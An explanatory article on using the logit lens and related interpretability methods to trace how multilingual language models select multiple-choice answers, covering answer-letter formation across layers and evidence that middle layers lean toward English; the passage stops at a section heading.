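# Using the logit lens to trace how multilingual language models answer multiple-choice reasoning questions

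## How the logit lens reads a multiple-choice answer inside a model

The logit lens shows what a language model would predict if its computation stopped early. A language model passes its input through dozens of layers before it produces a word, and its final step normally turns only the last layer's output into a prediction. The logit lens applies that same step to the output of an earlier layer. Repeating this at each layer traces the model's provisional predictions from the first layer to the last.

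A multilingual model that answers a question correctly in English will often get the same question wrong in Yoruba, although it evidently has the knowledge it needs. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) looked for the cause inside two model families, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They gave the models multiple-choice questions in as many as 122 languages and used the logit lens at every fourth layer to see how the model ranked the options at that point. Earlier studies of other models had found that the middle layers were closest to English whatever the language of the prompt, and Lim and colleagues wanted to know whether moving away from English makes the answers worse.

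### From the prompt to the next token

One passage in *The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a large set of reading comprehension questions, is about how most insects can fold their wings back along the body, which gives them more small places to hide from predators. The question is what this ability increases, and the options are food supply, hiding spaces, finding mates and flight speed. In the format that Lim and colleagues used, the prompt starts with an instruction to output the letter of the correct answer. The passage, the question and the four options, labelled A to D, come next, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The correct continuation is B.

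The model first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 2 models have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. A lookup table then converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model keeps one vector at each token position and updates it at every layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer the hidden state.

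A layer makes two additions to the residual stream. Its attention module brings in information from other positions in the prompt, and its feed-forward module, or MLP, transforms what is already at the position. Writing $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for the two additions:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

The hidden state at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, traces this idea of a shared running sum to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

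The model predicts its answer only at the last position, the end of "Answer:". Attention must carry whatever the model needs from the passage and the options to that position before the final layer, which is layer 42 in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Three operations then turn the last hidden state into a prediction. A final normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale. The unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Finally, the softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which gives positive probabilities that sum to one. If the model answers correctly, the token B has the highest probability.

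### Reading an earlier layer

In 2020 a writer under the name nostalgebraist tried the same final operations on the intermediate layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and called the method the logit lens. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, credit this as the first use of the unembedding matrix for the purpose. The whole method fits in one line:

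$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the provisional probability distribution over the next token at layer $\ell$. At the last layer it is the model's actual output.

The unembedding matrix can give a meaningful reading of layer 20, even though it is trained only on the final hidden state, because every layer adds to the same vector. The final state is therefore the state at layer 20 plus the contributions of the later layers. Ignoring normalisation, the final logit for B is likewise its logit at layer 20 plus the later layers' contributions to it. If layer 15 pushes the vector in the direction that the unembedding matrix maps to B, that push is still present at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it.

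As an invented example of a reading, suppose the lens gives the four answer letters these logits at an early layer and a late layer.

| Answer letter | Early logit | Early share | Late logit | Late share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 24.9% | 1 | 4.3% |
| B | 1.1 | 27.6% | 4 | 87.0% |
| C | 0.9 | 22.6% | 1 | 4.3% |
| D | 1.0 | 24.9% | 1 | 4.3% |

At the early layer, each letter gets about a quarter of the four letters' combined probability, as it would under blind guessing. At the late layer, B's logit is three higher than each of the others. Since *e* cubed is about 20, B is about 20 times as probable as each other letter and has 87% of the combined probability.

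The softmax runs over the entire vocabulary, so at an early layer the four letters together may hold a tiny fraction of the total probability, with nearly all the rest on tokens unrelated to the question. Shares calculated among the four letters alone hide this. These shares also depend on the scale of the vector. If the late logits in the example doubled to 2, 8, 2 and 2, the order of the letters would stay the same but B's share would rise from 87% to 99%. The normalisation therefore belongs in the formula, even though some authors drop it from their notation.

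A ranking has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the size of the lead. B already ranks first at the early layer, but only by a tenth of a logit, which could easily be noise. A researcher who counts how often the correct option ranks first would still score this layer as correct, like the late one. It takes many questions to tell whether the early leads are noise. If they are, the correct option will rank first on only about a quarter of the questions.

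Traces from real models often resemble the example. Barez and colleagues describe predictions that are diffuse in early layers and narrow in later ones, and Rai and colleagues connect the method to the view that a network repeatedly refines a single guess. On some tasks, however, the distribution stays flat through the early and middle layers, and a clear prediction appears only in the last few.

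### Scoring the letter or the wording

So far the answer has been a letter. An evaluator can also ignore the letters and measure the probability the model assigns to the wording of each option, such as "hiding spaces" or "flight speed", as a continuation of the prompt. Both methods are common, and they can give different answers.

Letter scoring is simpler because the prompt lists the options, each label is a single token, and one reading at the last position covers all four. The model can also compare the options, since they are all in the prompt. But it has to connect each option with its label, and the order of the options can affect its answer. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) therefore includes letter-scored runs with the options in their original order and in reverse.

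Text scoring usually leaves the list of options out of the prompt and scores each answer separately, so the order of the options has no effect. But an answer may have several tokens, and its probability is the product of each token's probability given the ones before, which penalises longer answers. Suppose one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has four tokens with 0.6 each. The short option wins by 0.25 to 0.13, even though the model gives every token of the long one a higher probability. Evaluators correct for this by averaging over tokens. *Models Know Models Best* (2026), a comparison of the two formats across 22 models, divides the logarithm of each option's probability by its number of tokens. With this correction, the long option in the example would win.

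Averaging doesn't correct for how common a phrase is. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes how a phrase can be probable either because it answers the question or because it is common. For example, "flight speed" might score higher than "hiding spaces" simply because people write it more often. One remedy is to subtract the phrase's log-probability without the question from its log-probability with the question, which leaves only the increase due to the question.

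*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) adds a hybrid method, in which the prompt lists the options without labels and the evaluator scores the full wording of each one. Lim and colleagues use a similar method, but their prompts label the options and they take the model's final answer from the letters. Inside the network, they also score the full wording of each option, normalised for length.

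Scoring an option's text can show which language an answer is in, which its letter can't. The correct label is B whether the prompt is in Portuguese or Khmer, so a layer where B becomes more probable than the other letters shows that an answer has emerged, but not in which language. The text of the option changes with the language. In the Portuguese version of the insect question, the correct option is "Esconderijos", and the lens can compare its probability with that of "Hiding spaces" at any layer.

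### The same questions in many languages

Such comparisons need parallel questions, which are the same questions and options in every language. If a model did worse on a Khmer school exam than on a Portuguese one, the Khmer exam might just be harder. With parallel questions, a difference in the model's answers, or in its trace through the layers, has to come from the language or the translation. Lim and colleagues used three parallel benchmarks.

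Belebele, the source of the insect question, has 900 questions on 488 short passages in 122 language variants, covering 115 languages, some of them in two scripts. Bandarkar and colleagues wrote the questions in English and had people fluent in both languages translate them without machine translation. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Four authors took a blind test on samples of the English questions and averaged 97.6%. A simple classifier that looked only at which words occur scored 28%, so the questions are hard to answer from that information alone. The insect passage mentions food, mates and flight, and a reader has to follow three sentences to see that folded wings help only with hiding.

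Belebele deliberately tests little reasoning, though. Bandarkar and colleagues left out questions that require common sense or several steps of inference because they wanted to measure little besides language comprehension. When a model fails a Belebele question in Yoruba, the first thing to suspect is that it didn't understand the Yoruba.

The second benchmark, mMMLU, is a translation of MMLU, a widely used English collection of exam-style questions on world knowledge and problem solving. Lim and colleagues count 15 languages, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 14 for the professional human translation. The extra one is presumably the English original. Asking the same questions in different languages shows how a model's accuracy differs between them. In the model card, gpt-oss-120b at its lowest reasoning setting scored 79.6% in French and 71.5% in Bengali.

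Lim and colleagues used mHellaSwag to test commonsense inference in 10 languages. The English original comes from *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019). Each item describes the start of an event, such as a woman chasing a dog around outside to give it a bath, and offers four continuations, one of them real. A language model generated the wrong ones, and an automatic filter kept those that other models could not easily distinguish from real ones. People got 95.6% right, while BERT-Large, the best model Zellers and colleagues tested, got 47.3%.

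mHellaSwag is machine-translated, which may matter less than it seems. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test of reading and mathematics in 43 languages, found that two models did no worse on machine translations than on human translations of the same questions. I would be cautious about applying this result to HellaSwag, because its wrong endings differ from the right one in how plausible they sound, and translation can easily blur that difference.

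Bandarkar and colleagues warn that even human translation can produce "translationese", a slightly unnatural style that may change the task from one language to another, so that scores are not strictly comparable with those in English. *Global MMLU*, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, reports that translated knowledge questions also carry over the cultural assumptions of the originals, and that model rankings change on the questions annotators marked as culturally sensitive. If a model's middle layers lean toward English on a question about American law, the subject may be as much the cause as any general tendency to work in English.

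### What a reading can establish

If the lens puts B far ahead at layer 24 for the insect question in Portuguese, the answer can be decoded from the hidden state at that layer, but the model may not use it. Later layers may build on that state, or they may bypass it and retrieve the answer again, through attention, from the part of the prompt that mentions hiding places. The trace could look the same either way. Barez and colleagues therefore call the logit lens correlational, because the tokens it decodes are at most information that someone could recover from the state. They also point out that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

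A reading that favors no letter is just as ambiguous. If the four letters have similar probabilities at layer 10, the model may not have worked out the answer yet, or it may represent the answer in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot decode. Later variants, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, are designed to correct for this mismatch. The answer may also be represented at another position, such as the tokens of the correct option, and reach the end of the prompt only some layers later.

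To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change its hidden states. Steering adds a chosen vector (the steering vector) to a hidden state as the model runs, to see whether the output shifts accordingly. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another, for example from the English version of a question into the Yoruba version, to see whether the answer changes. Experiments on multilingual models have used both the logit lens and these interventions to study at which layer the answer forms and in which language.

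## How a model settles on an answer letter in English

Tracing how models answer in English provides a baseline for comparing languages. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses the logit lens and activation patching to follow the answer letter through three open models: Olmo 7B Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from one of the families that Lim and colleagues studied. Olmo and Llama have 32 layers and Qwen has 28.

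Wiegreffe and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions each from MMLU and HellaSwag, the English originals of two of the multilingual benchmarks, and added a simple task of their own about colors. They asked every question with the correct option in each of the four positions, so a model that always answered A would score 25%. In the main experiments, the prompt began with three solved examples. The traces average only over questions that the model answered correctly, and traces for wrong answers may look different.

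### When the letters appear

At each layer, Wiegreffe and colleagues applied the lens at the last position and recorded the scores of A, B, C and D, along with the highest score of any other token. They also tracked the gap between the scores of the predicted letter and the next-best letter, because all four letters can score far above the rest of the vocabulary while their own scores are level. This can happen when the model is about to output a letter but nothing yet favors one of them.

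Patching needs two versions of a question, both of which the model answers correctly. In the insect question from Belebele, "hiding spaces" could be option A in one version and option B in the other. The researcher reruns the A version but, at one layer, replaces the hidden state at the last position with the state from the B version. If the model switches to B, the choice had reached the last position by that layer. If it still answers A, either the copied state did not yet contain the choice, or later layers overrode it with information from the rest of the prompt, where the correct label is still A.

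In Olmo, the switch came at layer 24. Copying the state from an earlier layer did not change the predicted letter, although layers 22 and 23 had a small effect on HellaSwag. The letter appeared later in the logit lens. Its score rose most at layers 26 and 29, and its lead over the other letters grew at layers 26, 27 and 29. In the last three layers, its score rose far above that of every other token in the vocabulary, giving it nearly all the probability.

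For about two layers, the state at the last position already determined the answer, but the lens barely showed it. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model needs a couple of layers to turn this information into a higher score for the letter.

The key layers differed between models but hardly between datasets, even though some datasets were much harder for Olmo than others. In Qwen, layer 20 fairly strongly favored A, perhaps because "A" is such a common token, and the four letters behaved alike only from about layer 22. A researcher who looked only at layer 20 would count many questions as answered correctly just because the correct option was A.

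Olmo was about as accurate without the solved examples, but the predicted letter did not lead the rest of the vocabulary by as much, and all four letters dipped temporarily at layer 28. How high a letter rises therefore depends partly on how clearly the prompt establishes the format.

### The heads that promote the letter

An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives a weight to every earlier position in the prompt, collects information mainly from the positions with the largest weights (it "attends" to them), and adds the result to the residual stream. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can apply the unembedding matrix to one component's contribution alone. With $c$ for that contribution and $r$ for the scale that the final normalisation divides by:

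$$\Delta = \frac{1}{r} W_U c$$

The vector $\Delta$ lists how much the component adds directly to each token's logit. If a head adds 3 to B and 1 to each of A, C and D, it raises the four letters' logits by 1.5 on average, and B's by 1.5 more than that average.

In Olmo, the feed-forward modules raised all four letters together, and attention separated them. The feed-forward modules have about twice as many parameters as the attention modules, but only attention can draw on earlier parts of the prompt, which is necessary for matching an option to its label. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 attention heads had a noticeable effect on any letter, and Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the switch at layer 24 to a single head.

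A year earlier, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, had found a similarly sparse pattern in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 80-layer model with 70 billion parameters. They used six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla does well. Of its roughly 5,200 attention heads and feed-forward modules, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive direct contributions to the correct letter. When they copied in the outputs of all 45 from a prompt with a different correct letter, the model largely switched to that letter. Some of the 45 were heads that attended from the last position to the label of the correct option and raised that letter's score, which they named correct letter heads. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) studies heads that identify the correct option and calls them select-and-copy heads.

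The hidden state at "B" cannot contain "hiding spaces", because the label comes before the option's text and no position in these models can attend to later ones. The correct letter heads therefore need information from elsewhere to find the right label. Lieberum and colleagues traced it to another group of heads, the content gatherers, which attend from the last position to the end of the correct option's text. The most prominent content gatherer, in layer 24 of 80, adds little to the letter's logit directly, but patching it has a large effect on the answer because the correct letter heads use its output to find the label. The strongest correct letter head is in layer 40.

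Chinchilla picks out the text of the right option well before it promotes the letter. This part of the analysis was preliminary, and the model may also reach the letter by a second route. For example, the state at label C can contain information about whether option A or B was correct.

Lieberum and colleagues also studied which feature the correct letter heads match on. They compressed the feature into three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary prompts, and it looked like a position in a list, such as "second item". But when they used random capital letters as labels, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. When the labels were digits, Chinchilla did the task badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently respond to both list position and the familiar letters themselves.

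### Separating the format from the answer

A model can pick out the correct answer text and still give the wrong letter. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% when Lieberum and colleagues scored the letters, about the same as guessing, and 32% when they scored the answer text. The 70-billion version scored 68% on letters and 65% on text. To check whether the format was the obstacle, they wrote questions that require no knowledge, only matching an option to a given word fragment. Only the largest model beat chance. The smaller ones spread their probability evenly over the four letters, so they had learned to answer with a letter but not to select the correct one.

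The color task of Wiegreffe and colleagues works the same way. A typical item states that corn is yellow, asks what color corn is, and offers yellow, grey, blue and pink. Without the options, every model they tested produced the right color word on every item, so a wrong letter must result from the multiple-choice format. Many models were perfect or nearly perfect on this task but scored much lower on MMLU and HellaSwag, so most of their mistakes on those benchmarks come from the questions themselves.

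The color task also shows when a model learns the multiple-choice format. Olmo's developers saved copies of the base model throughout its training, which took about 652,000 steps. Between steps 80,000 and 100,000, accuracy on the color task rose from near chance to near 100%, while the model was still poor at the harder benchmarks. At that stage the correct letter led by only a small margin, which kept growing with further training even though accuracy had leveled off.

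Even the fully trained base model had smaller and more variable margins on MMLU and HellaSwag than on the color task, including on questions it answered correctly. A narrow lead in the last layers can therefore reflect a hard question in a model that has mastered the format. With translated questions, it could reflect either a hard question or trouble with the format, and a color task in Yoruba would help distinguish the two.

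### Where the answer becomes readable in other models

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) looked for the transition in 28 open models by comparing two measurements at each layer, latent accuracy and intrinsic dimension. Latent accuracy is the share of questions on which the lens ranks the correct option first. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points without losing information. A rolled-up sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two because, although it takes up three-dimensional space, two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. In this study, each point is the vector at the last position for one question.

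They estimated the dimension from the distances between neighboring points. One of their three estimators uses the distance $r_1$ from a point to its nearest neighbor and the distance $r_2$ to its second-nearest. If the points are spread evenly around it in $d$ dimensions, then

$$P(r_2/r_1 > x) = x^{-d}$$

In two dimensions, a quarter of the points have a second neighbor more than twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, only about one point in a thousand does. The observed ratios therefore give an estimate of $d$.

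The vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but the estimates of their dimension mostly fell between 5 and 37. In the outputs of the feed-forward modules, the dimension rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle of the network and then fell. On MMLU, the sharpest increase in latent accuracy always came after the peak. This rise and fall appeared only where the model did clearly better than chance, which excludes many of the older models. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU, for example, the GPT-2 models scored between 21% and 25%, while Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 50%.

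Joshi and colleagues interpret the fall in dimension as compression just before the model commits to an answer, but they stress that the evidence is correlational. The pattern is also weaker on science and mathematics, where they report that the dimension is flatter and accuracy rises steadily. The states at the last position would probably become simpler anyway once the model only has to output one of a few letters, whether it is still choosing an option at that point or only labelling one it has already chosen.

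A smaller study, *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), reports exact layers. The researchers ran four models on 100 questions from each of four datasets. They ranked the four answer letters at every layer and looked for the layer where the average rank of the letter the model finally outputs improves the most. The table shows the results for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. A rank of 1 is the highest, and a random order would give an average of 2.5.

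| Model | Layer of largest improvement | Average rank one layer earlier | Average rank at that layer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 2.54 | 1.52 | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97 | 1.36 | 76% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42 | 1.01 | 86% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 2.45 | 1.73 | 72% |

Every trace has a steepest step, even if the model settles on its answer gradually. In Qwen3 the change is abrupt, and the final answer nearly always ranks first one layer after the step. In Llama and Granite the answer's ranking keeps improving for many layers, and in Mistral the answer is partly readable before the step.

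The position of the step is stronger evidence that the layers where it occurs convert a choice into a letter. It was the same on all four datasets for Qwen3 and Mistral, and on three of the four for Llama and Granite, although the questions ranged from common sense to graduate-level science. If the step marked the end of the reasoning, harder questions might push it later. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model has a fixed number of layers and may simply get the harder questions wrong.

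### Labels other than A to D

Changing the labels is a more direct test because the question and the options stay the same. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle-to-late layers gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, even though the prompt did not use those labels. At layer 29 the model switched abruptly to the correct new letter. Qwen did the same at layer 23 of 28. With the digits 1 to 4, a much more common way to label options, the probability of A to D stayed negligible.

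Patching also pointed to layer 29. States from a prompt with the unusual letters made Olmo output the new letter only from that layer onwards, five layers later than with ordinary labels. Layer 29 was also the key layer when the two prompts had the correct option in the same position and differed only in whether the labels were letters or digits. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the correct option and layer 29 the label at that position.

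Roman numerals had a similar effect on Qwen3 in the experiments of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal. From layer 25 on, latent accuracy averaged 57% with roman numerals and 70% with letters, but final accuracy was 77% with roman numerals and 72% with letters. The model could answer the questions just as well with roman numerals, but it took more layers for the answer to become readable as a label.

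### A choice before the letter

All of these traces come from the last position, where the model has to produce a label. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked earlier in the prompt, at the line break after the last option. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the correct option from the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. On easy school science questions, the probes could do this from the middle layers at the line break, before the model had processed the word "Answer".

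They then shuffled the labels and left the options in place. At the line break, the probes could still recover the correct option's position in the list, but not its new letter. At the end of the prompt, the late layers contained the letter, but the position was no longer readable. This is good evidence that the two models represent the chosen option before its label.

Wong and colleagues patched only the part of the state that the probes read. This hardly affected the output letter when done at the line break, but had a strong effect at the final token. This leaves open whether the model uses the early signal in the form the probes found. The model may hold the same information at several positions, so changing one has little effect, or the probes may have picked up a by-product that the model doesn't use. Both models are also fairly small.

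When a model writes out its reasoning, the letter that can be read from its internal states may not be its final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter model's states just before the model first mentioned an option it would not choose. That option could be read from the states 79% of the time, and the final answer only 30%.

A late jump in a letter's probability may mark the point where the model converts its choice into a label, after most of the reasoning is over. If the probability of B jumps at the same layer in Portuguese and in Khmer, the model may still have worked out the answer at different layers in the two languages. If it jumps later in Khmer, the model may have needed more layers to process the question, or only to connect an option in Khmer script with a Latin letter. Scoring the wording of the options in both languages, instead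 of their letters, avoids the labeling step. Patching experiments need controls that separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the option's meaning.

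## Llama-2 and the evidence for English in the middle layers

It is worth scoring each option in English as well as in the prompt's language, because English words that don't appear in the prompt often rank highly in a multilingual model's middle layers. The first evidence came from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which applied the logit lens to all three sizes of Llama 2 as they completed non-English prompts. In the middle layers, the lens usually gave the English word for the answer, and the word in the requested language overtook it only near the final layer. Researchers now call the language whose tokens rank highest in the middle layers the model's latent language.

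English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's two trillion training tokens. Chinese made up only 0.13%, but that is still 2.6 billion tokens, enough for the model to handle simple Chinese prompts.

### Prompts with one right word

The lens returns tokens, and many tokens don't belong to any one language. For instance, "an" is a word in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore wrote prompts with one obvious answer whose language was clear. They searched Llama 2's vocabulary for Chinese words that take a single token and have a single-token English translation, and found 139, mostly nouns. They also ran the tests in German, French and Russian, leaving out words that begin with the same token as their English equivalent.

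The experiments used three tasks. A translation prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), and stops at the opening quotation mark where the Chinese word, 花, should go. A repetition prompt has the same layout, but the model only has to copy a word. A cloze prompt gives two solved examples, then describes something with its name left out, such as a thing that grows in gardens and that people often give as a gift.

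At each layer, they took the lens's distribution at the last position and read off the probability of the answer in each language. Many words take several tokens, and a tokenizer can split the same word in more than one way, so they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could start the word:

$$P_\ell(\text{English}) = \sum_{t \in \mathrm{Start}(\text{flower})} p_\ell(t)$$

The set Start(flower) contains the beginnings of the word, such as "fl" and "flow", with and without a space in front. Start(花) contains the character's token and the first of the bytes that encode it. These sums slightly overestimate the probability of each language, since "fl" could also be the start of "flag". The probabilities of the two languages need not add up to one, because unrelated tokens also receive some probability, and in the early layers they receive nearly all of it.

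### From "flower" to 花

When the last French word is "fleur", the 7-billion-parameter model correctly outputs 花. Several layers earlier, the lens's top token is "flower", although the prompt contains no English.

Averaged over all the words, the results for the translation and cloze prompts followed the same pattern in all three sizes of Llama-2, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. In the largest, neither the Chinese word nor the English one has noticeable probability in layers 1 to 40. The entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, is about 14 bits in these layers, equivalent to an even spread over 16,000 tokens, or half the vocabulary. In layers 41 to 70 the entropy falls to 1 or 2 bits, equivalent to two to four equally likely tokens, and the English word is more probable than the Chinese one. In layers 71 to 80 the Chinese word is more probable.

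Wendler and colleagues suggest that the early layers piece words together from their tokens and combine them into larger units of meaning, which the model needs before it can predict anything.

The pattern only partly held in the repetition task. A model can copy a word without knowing what it means, yet in German, French and Russian the probability of the English word still rose first. In Chinese, the probability of the right character rose together with that of the English word or ahead of it. Wendler and colleagues think this may be because every Chinese word in the test has its own token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Their Estonian results don't fit this explanation well. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, but on the repetition task Estonian behaved much like Chinese, overtaking English in the middle layers. When the model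 translated into Estonian, English came first again.

Mistral 7B, a model from another developer, gave results consistent with Llama 2's.

### An English-leaning concept or an English translation

The simplest explanation is that Llama 2 translates the prompt into English, finds the answer there and translates it back. Many people already assumed this. Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 Estonian news report that describes a machine thinking in English and translating the conversation at the last moment.

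They favor a weaker reading, in which the middle layers represent concepts in a "concept space" that belongs to no particular language. On this view, the concept of a flower lies closer to the token "flower" than to 花 only because the model saw much more English in training. The lens has to return a token, so it returns the nearest one, "flower".

Their evidence is a measure of how much of the hidden state bears on the next token at all. Each token has its own row in the unembedding matrix, a vector $u_t$, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state. Any part of the state that is perpendicular to the token vectors adds nothing to the logits, so the lens cannot detect it. Token energy, $E$, compares how closely the state aligns with the token vectors to how closely those vectors align with one another:

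$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean of } \cos^2(h, u_t) \text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{mean of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t) \text{ over all pairs } s, t}$$

A typical token vector would score 100%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the hidden state scored around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% just as Chinese overtook English.

If the model produced the English word in the middle layers the same way it produces the Chinese one in the last layers, token energy should rise in the middle layers too. It stayed flat, so most of the hidden state must contain something else, such as the context and the language to answer in. This counts against the idea that the model first forms a complete English answer and then starts again from it. It doesn't prove that the concepts are language-neutral, because token energy doesn't measure what the other directions contain, and the lens may favor English tokens for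 unrelated reasons.

### Models with less English in their training

If English leads because it dominated the training text, training on a different mixture of languages should change the latent language. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three models with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers each. The test used 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. When a word had more than one token, the tokens' probabilities were multiplied. The table shows which language led in the middle layers for each answer language.

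| Model | Training text | Japanese answer | Chinese answer | French answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2 plus 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese | English, some Japanese | English, some Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% English, 50% Japanese | Japanese | Japanese | English |

LLM-jp favored Japanese as its latent language when producing a Chinese answer and English when producing a French one. It favored Japanese even though Zhong and colleagues had chosen words written with different characters in Chinese and Japanese. The latent language therefore depends on the language of the answer as well as on the training text.

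They also examined what changes when a model switches from the latent language to the output language. For 30 words, they subtracted Swallow's hidden state at layer 26, close to where English peaks, from the final state at layer 40. Adding the average difference to the layer 26 state changed the top tokens from English to Japanese. Most of the difference was in a small number of the vector's 5,120 coordinates. One vector can switch the language of different words while keeping their meaning, which suggests that the model represents language and meaning partly separately, as the concept-space reading requires.

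Other results are harder to reconcile with language-neutral concepts. Zhong and colleagues asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. The answer is April, but Llama 2's middle layers favored "nine", for September, when American schools start. The right answer appeared only in the later layers. LLM-jp did not show this pattern. September and April are different concepts, so in this case Llama 2's bias toward English affected the content of its provisional answer as well as the wording.

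A follow-up, *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), included a question in Japanese about the official language of "our country". Llama 2 answered English, while Swallow and a newer LLM-jp answered Japanese. The paper had only 49 such questions, and "our country" is ambiguous unless the model infers the country from the language of the prompt.

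The follow-up also covered models specialized in Chinese, French and Arabic. Models trained from scratch on a balanced mixture mostly favored their specialized language in the middle layers when working in that language. Models adapted from an English-dominated model used both English and their specialized language, usually favoring English. The French model Lucie was an exception among the balanced models. It sometimes favored English words, probably because many of them are also French words.

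Training on a balanced mix of many languages weakens English's lead but doesn't remove it. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) studied the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23, which Cohere built for 23 languages. When the model translated from English to Chinese, several languages were active in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. English was still the strongest. In Llama 3.1 8B, English led in most layers and few other languages appeared. Cohere has not published Aya-23's training text, so outsiders can't check how balanced it was.

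### Ordinary sentences

A model might process ordinary text differently from a list of word pairs. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used sentences from Wikipedia. When Llama 3 8B processed Chinese text, its hidden states from about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32 were closer to the English translation of the next token than to the Chinese token. In Baichuan-2, which Wu and colleagues describe as Chinese-dominant, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the text was English.

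Their hypothesis takes its name from a theory in neuroscience, in which a central hub in the brain combines meaning from vision, hearing and other sources. They propose that a language model likewise places inputs with the same meaning close together, whatever their form, and that the lens can read this shared space in the model's dominant language. The pattern also appears with code and images. After a comma in a Python list, the middle layers of Llama 2 favored the word "and", which is how an English list might continue. When LLaVA, a model that also accepts images, processed a plain color, the nearest token in some middle layers was the name of that color more than 20% of the time. A plain color contains no words to translate, so at least in this case the English token seems to reflect what the input means.

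In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models continue open-ended sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether an English equivalent of each generated word appeared among the tokens the lens decoded. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but "du" and "le" did not. Across the generated sentences, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while in Llama and Aya, words such as prepositions and articles rarely did.

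The share of Mandarin words that passed through English was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya-23 35B. Aya has the most multilingual training of the four and Gemma the least, but Schut and colleagues think that model size may also matter. These percentages are not comparable with the probabilities that Wendler and colleagues measured, because a word counted if GPT-4o judged that its English equivalent or a close synonym appeared among the decoded tokens.

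Schut and colleagues argue that the models make decisions about meaning in a space centered on English rather than in a universal concept space. Part of their evidence is that steering vectors taken from English text worked better than vectors from the output language. They also offer two ways to reconcile their findings with those of Wendler and colleagues. A model may encode a concept in several forms but use only some of them, and open-ended writing may work differently from picking one correct word.

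Both sides agree that the middle-layer states for content words lie closer to English than to other languages. But English function words appear in the lens output less often than content words do, which is evidence against a literal translation step. If the model first composed a full English sentence, "the" and "of" should appear about as often as "lake".

### A shared space without a dominant language

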